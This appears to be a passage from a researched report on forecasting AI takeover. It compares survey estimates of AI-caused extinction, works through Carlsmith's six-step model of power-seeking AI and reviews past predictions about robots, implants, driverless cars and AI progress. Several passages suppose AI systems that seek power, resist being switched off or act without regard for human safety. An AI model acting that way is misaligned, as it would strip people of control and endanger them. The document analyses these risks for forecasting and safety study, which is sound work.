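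The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results FRI published in 2023, tested whether debate would bring such estimates together. FRI recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest mostly specialists in particular risks. They argued in teams for months and could win money for persuasive explanations, but hardly anyone changed their mind. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

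IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent" but omits the superforecasters' estimate, which was about an eighth of that.

In a follow-up published in 2024, FRI brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They were much closer on the chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with a median of 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics, so much of their disagreement was about speed. Another follow-up scored the tournament's short-term forecasts and found no clear difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters, which leaves little reason to prefer the extinction estimates of one over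 the other on the basis of their records.

The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |
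| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same, if AI development continued unimpeded | 40–60% |
| 241 language models | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |

People who come to a talk on existential risk are more likely to be worried about it already, so the Harvard figure is a poor guide to what other people think. The last row comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The middle 90% of the models' answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same text, including articles about these surveys.

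Critics also object to asking the question at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their complaint that the wording promotes the idea of AI as a threat to human existence and draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. Researchers could answer 0%, and some did, but people are bad at expressing tiny probabilities as percentages. When FRI instead asked members of the public for odds of "1 in" some number and gave them examples of rare events, their estimates of the chance of extinction fell by several orders of magnitude. An answer of 1% to an unfamiliar question may therefore mean little more than "very unlikely".

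Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Someone can give disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else, so the two results are compatible. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about 70% of researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in authoritarian governments using AI to control people, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

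### Multiplying Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides its forecast into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070. It gives each step a probability that assumes any earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People are able to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
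| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's original estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in 2022. In the original calculation, the probabilities of the first five steps multiply to 5.4%. This is probably the closest figure in this literature to a probability of AI takeover, because it covers a lasting loss of power whether or not anyone dies.

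Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects disaster, calls the main danger of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step more than about 90%, so an event looks less likely the more steps they divide it into. In 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six obstacles, each with a 50% chance of stopping him. People also tend to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, the safeguards would have proved worse than expected, which should raise the chance of the next step.

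The reply is that multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the steps before it, and that it can mislead in either direction. Someone could list five things that all have to go right for humanity to survive, give each a 70% chance, and arrive at an 83% chance of disaster. Leaving out a necessary step also makes an event look too likely. Carlsmith's answer is sensitive to his first five numbers. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%.

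Both sides have a point, and a forecaster can guard against the bias by also estimating the final event directly. If the two answers differ greatly, at least one is wrong. The table is most useful for showing where people disagree. Two people who both give a 5% chance might differ completely about whether AI will seek power and whether anyone could stop it, so they would draw different conclusions from an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in.

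### AGI dates are not takeover dates

None of these surveys includes a question about robots or enhanced people taking control. AI Impacts' question comes closest, but it combines extinction with disempowerment, so a respondent's 10% estimate could mostly reflect either one. It also refers to the whole human species, so it would probably not cover rule by a small human elite using implants or obedient machines.

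Two polls for news organisations asked more directly about control. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The question set no date, and "likely" could mean a 55% chance to one person and 95% to another. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, while others thought it was low or declined to estimate it.

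Other questions are about deaths or financial losses. In spring 2026, FRI asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A takeover in which people lived comfortably but had no power would not qualify. In the study that IDM describes, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but $100 billion in losses was enough to count as one, so an event could qualify without a takeover.

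People often use forecasts for AGI as forecasts for takeover because they lack a better date, but this could make the predicted date too late. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of its 2023 survey argues that AI could kill everyone before it reached either high-level machine intelligence or full automation of labour. An AI system that was excellent at hacking and persuasion but very bad at half of all office jobs would not be AGI by FRI's definition, but it might still be dangerous.

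The AGI date could also be much too early for a takeover, because AGI might never seek power, or people might keep it under control. FRI's definition leaves out the robots that some kinds of takeover would need. To turn an AGI date into a takeover forecast, a forecaster would have to estimate the chance that a takeover follows and how long it would take. If there were a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 5% chance that it led to a takeover within ten years, AGI arriving by 2050 would add about 2 percentage points to the chance of a takeover by 2060. The 40% comes from a panel of experts, but the 5% is made up, and no survey has yet produced a better number.

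## How past predictions about robots, cyborgs and AI turned out

Nobody can check a takeover forecast until its date arrives, but people have been predicting dates for intelligent machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Predicted dates for machines that work in the physical world have usually been too early, while recent forecasts of when AI software would be able to do something have more often been too late.

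### Takeover and merger

| Forecaster | Year made | Prediction | Year due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Warwick | 1997 | Robots with the brain power of cats | 2002 | Failed |
| Kevin Warwick | 1997 | Robots more intelligent than people | 2007 to 2047 | Not yet due |
| Kevin Warwick | 1999 | Computers at least as powerful as human brains | 2019 to 2029 | Not yet due, and "powerful" is undefined |
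| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Cheap computers with the processing power of a brain | 2020s | About right, if his estimate for the brain is right |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer that judges can't tell from a person in conversation (the Turing test) | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Humans merge with far more intelligent machines | 2045 | Not yet due |
| James Lovelock | 2019 | Electronic beings replace humans as the dominant intelligence | None | Impossible to check |

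Warwick argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that a takeover was almost inevitable. Companies would automate to save money, arms races would push armies to give robots more independence, and machines that could modify themselves might come to resist being switched off. The prediction about cats comes from the book's blurb, which gives no measure of brain power. The roboticist Moravec measured it by computing speed, and in 2004 he rated the self-navigating vehicles his company was building at about the level of a guppy.

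Warwick hoped that implants would let people keep up with machines. When Salon's *Professor cyborg* profiled him in 1999, he planned to have electronics connected to his nerves within 18 months. The project, which he ran himself, took more than two years. His larger claims are harder to check. He told Marshall, in an interview for the magazine *Computing*, that humans could be at the mercy of computers by 2050, but "could" is consistent with almost any outcome. Boran's *Where man and machine will meet* reports that he also predicted, without giving a date, that many people would choose to become cyborgs.

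Moravec's forecast rests on a calculation. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he compares the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and concludes that the retina does the work of a computer running 1,000 million instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so it would need

1,000 million × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions per second

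He then extrapolated the fall in computing prices and predicted, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. He was close, as a graphics card that does roughly 100 trillion calculations per second went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, or around $1,000 in 1998 money. But no robot running on such a card can do what a person can, so even an accurate hardware forecast was a poor guide to when capable robots would arrive.

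Moravec had given earlier dates too. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce the necessary computer in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he thought it would take about 20, with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. Both forecasts depended on funding that never came. In the mid-1980s he switched to extrapolating from the trend in computer prices, which gave 2020 or 2030. He later raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold, but the date barely moved because prices had also begun to fall faster.

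Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, argues that many technologies improve exponentially and will together produce machines that surpass and merge with people. His date for the Turing test is unusually clear, and *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses it as an example of a prediction that can be checked without rewording. Thirty-four volunteers later judged 105 of the predictions about 2019 in a book he published in 1999. They rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on the rest, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. He did especially badly on virtual reality, where he expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room.

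Kurzweil had done better with his predictions for 2009, 86% of which he rated correct himself. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* point out that a charitable judge will call vague predictions true and a strict one will call them false. They add that misunderstood predictions tend to be judged false, because most random predictions would be. Getting a quarter of such detailed claims roughly right after 20 years may be quite good, but it is a weak reason to plan around 2045.

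Lovelock saw AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play games at a superhuman level, as a sign that the age of electronic life had begun. Powell reports in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that Lovelock expected electronic beings to become a million times smarter than people and perhaps to remake the planet in ways that would kill us, though he doubted they would attack us. He gave no date, so a lack of progress cannot prove his prediction wrong.

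### Driverless cars, delivery robots and Optimus

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces 20 predictions about self-driving cars that were current among major executives in 2017. Brooks counts all 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 as failures. He chose the list and applies a strict standard, under which a car that sometimes needs advice from a remote human is not self-driving. A more lenient judge might give some credit for Waymo, which had roughly 1,800 cars carrying passengers in five American cities by August 2025. But Waymo's service is still far from the private driverless cars that people expected in 2017.

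Tesla missed more recent targets for its taxi service, which began in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but in November he said it would double, to about 60. He had also wanted the service to operate in six more metropolitan areas by then, but Tesla started no such service in any of them.

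Waymo's cars still depend on people in ways that matter for a takeover. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some stopped and requested confirmation from staff. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked the streets. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Robots without human helpers would face the same small problems, and would be most likely to face them when infrastructure was failing.

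Delivery robots have spread more slowly than Lee expected when he saw Starship's robots on a university campus. Brooks notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that each food delivery still involves at least three people: one to load the robot, one to unload it, and one who can take over remotely. Nobody has convincingly demonstrated a robot that takes a parcel from a van, climbs the front steps and leaves it inside the door.

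In July 2024 Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. By late 2026, Tesla had only begun early production. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Musk now aims to start selling them to the public by the end of 2027 and has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow". His forecast of a thousand Neuralink patients by 2026 was even further off.

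Lichtenberg also reports that Bank of America predicted manufacturers would ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026. They shipped about 22,500 in the first half, so they would have to ship three times as many in the second half to meet the forecast. The bank expects three billion humanoids by 2060, but nobody can check that for decades.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored himself every year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and in some he also gives a year by which it will have happened.

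| Prediction made in 2018 | Date | Brooks's latest assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | No earlier than 2027 | Correct, called six months early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called 18 months early |
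| Driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up point in a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Claimed as accurate, because Waymo's cars still need human help |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

In mid-2026 Brooks scored seven of his dated predictions early, which left 19 open. His record is much better than the executives', but the format of his predictions helps him. A prediction that robots will not care for the elderly before 2028 is correct whether they start in 2029 or never. Brooks now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them as "not wrong" when the years arrive.

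He also judges his own borderline cases. By the start of 2025, Waymo offered a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had ruled out before 2032. He argues that it isn't the same because remote workers help the cars and passengers can't always choose where to get in. That description is fair, but his date was about eight years too late for someone who only wanted to know when they could take a taxi without a driver. To his credit, he relaxed the definition for the 50-city prediction to allow remote help, which made it harder for him to be right.

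His predictions with both a start and an end date are a better test of his judgement. He correctly expected a new approach to take over AI between 2023 and 2027, and thought someone had already published the key idea, but he didn't foresee that the approach would be language models. His newest prediction about robots is that the dexterity of robot hands in actual use will "remain pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He allows that it may improve markedly before then, so he and his critics could easily disagree about whether the prediction came true.

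Gary Marcus, another well-known sceptic, also scores his own predictions. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and predicts that home humanoids in 2026 will be "all demo and very little product". Sceptics who predict that something difficult won't happen within a year should expect high scores, because most difficult things don't happen in any given year, but they can still do badly in the year when it does happen.

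### When software beat the forecasts

In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2035. AI systems did it in July 2025. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 and perhaps in 2023. In FRI's spring 2026 survey, the panel forecast AI's time horizon for the end of that year, and AI reached that level before the survey closed. FRI has concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

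These errors are a good reason to move an expert's date for a software benchmark earlier. They are a weaker reason to move the date when AI will replace office workers, because companies train their models for the kinds of skill that benchmarks measure. Experts in the middle of the range have recently been too slow, but that doesn't make the fastest forecasts right. *AI 2027*'s software forecasts for 2025, for example, were too fast.

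### Whether AI is always 20 years away

Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

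That conclusion rested on a mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The spreadsheet column that seemed to identify experts recorded how each person had justified their prediction. Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted people by occupation, 54% of researchers working on general AI predicted it would arrive within 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers.

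About a third of the predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years away, although experts are popularly said to always give that range. There is even less support for the idea that people expect AI to arrive at the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In a 1973 survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie, the most common answer for human-level AI was "More than 50 years", according to MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made the known public predictions of that period, but Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count his survey as one prediction.

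The complaint that the predicted date keeps receding is partly right. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that the median forecast had moved back by about one year per calendar year. Since then, forecasts of high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys have moved closer, from 45 years away in 2016 to about 17 years away in December 2024. Someone who always answered "20 years" would not produce that change, though the latest answer is close to 20 years.

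### Who makes predictions, and which ones people record

By 2018, AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), so Armstrong and Sotala's 95 were a small sample. Even a complete list would be biased, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who each write a book about 2050 and expect AI in different decades. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may not, and a researcher who collected their predictions would then find only early dates. The original database also listed Kurzweil's side of a bet about the Turing test as a prediction but left out his opponent's.

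Surveys reduce this problem because people answer whether or not they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts cleaned the database, leaving 65 predictions, and found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). Optimists are also more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* notes that researchers on general AI gave dates about 20 years earlier than other AI researchers, and suggests that bias could explain much of the gap. The gap could also exist because researchers on general AI are closer to the work and know something the others don't.

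A reader who finds a public prediction of AI by 2040 might therefore add up to ten years for publication bias, and perhaps more for optimism. These corrections still look sensible for robots, but they come from predictions made before modern language models, and experts' recent mistakes about software have mostly been to predict advances too late.

### Driverless cars or language models

Another way to use the record is to find a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and assume the new case will go the same way. This is called the outside view because it ignores the details of the new case. It guards against wishful thinking, but the forecaster still has to choose which past cases count as similar.

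If humanoid robots are now where driverless cars were in 2009, and take as long to develop, people will be able to buy a generally useful one in about 2041. Waymo's cars were already on the road in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. Even in 2041, most homes and factories would not have a robot. If robots are instead where language models were in 2019, and progress as quickly, useful ones will arrive by about 2030. OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs in 2019, and ChatGPT came out less than four years later.

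Like driverless cars, robots can injure people and meet endless unusual situations, and a company has to build each one. The argument for comparing them to language models instead is that robots now learn in much the same way, and that a better general model, GPT-6 Astra, quickly made ordinary robot arms more capable. Most robot mistakes also matter less than a car's, since a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again.

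Brooks distinguishes the speed of research from the speed of deployment. Robot software could improve as fast as language models while the number of robots in use grew much more slowly. He was surprised by how quickly SpaceX increased launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. The total number of launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for complex technology. At that rate, annual output of humanoid robots would take nearly ten years to rise from 45,000 to a million.

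Driverless cars are only a partial guide to how soon robots could take over. Robots that had to run power stations without people would need to handle rare failures by themselves, which driverless cars still can't do. But much of the delay with cars came from the need to avoid killing anyone. Machines built for war, or controlled by an AI system operating without regard for human safety, could be used without meeting that requirement.

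The choice of class matters just as much for implants. Warwick and Musk talk about them as if they were computers, which get cheaper and better every few years. Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, suggest much slower adoption. American regulators approved them for deaf adults in 1984, and more than 40 years later people with normal hearing still don't get them. Laser eye surgery is a more encouraging precedent for enhancement, since millions of people who could have worn glasses have chosen it. But it takes minutes, leaves no device in the body and gives an obvious benefit. A brain implant would require surgery inside the skull, and so far would give a healthy person little that a phone doesn't. Cochlear implants seem the better comparison, at least until a brain implant can do something for healthy people that nothing else can.
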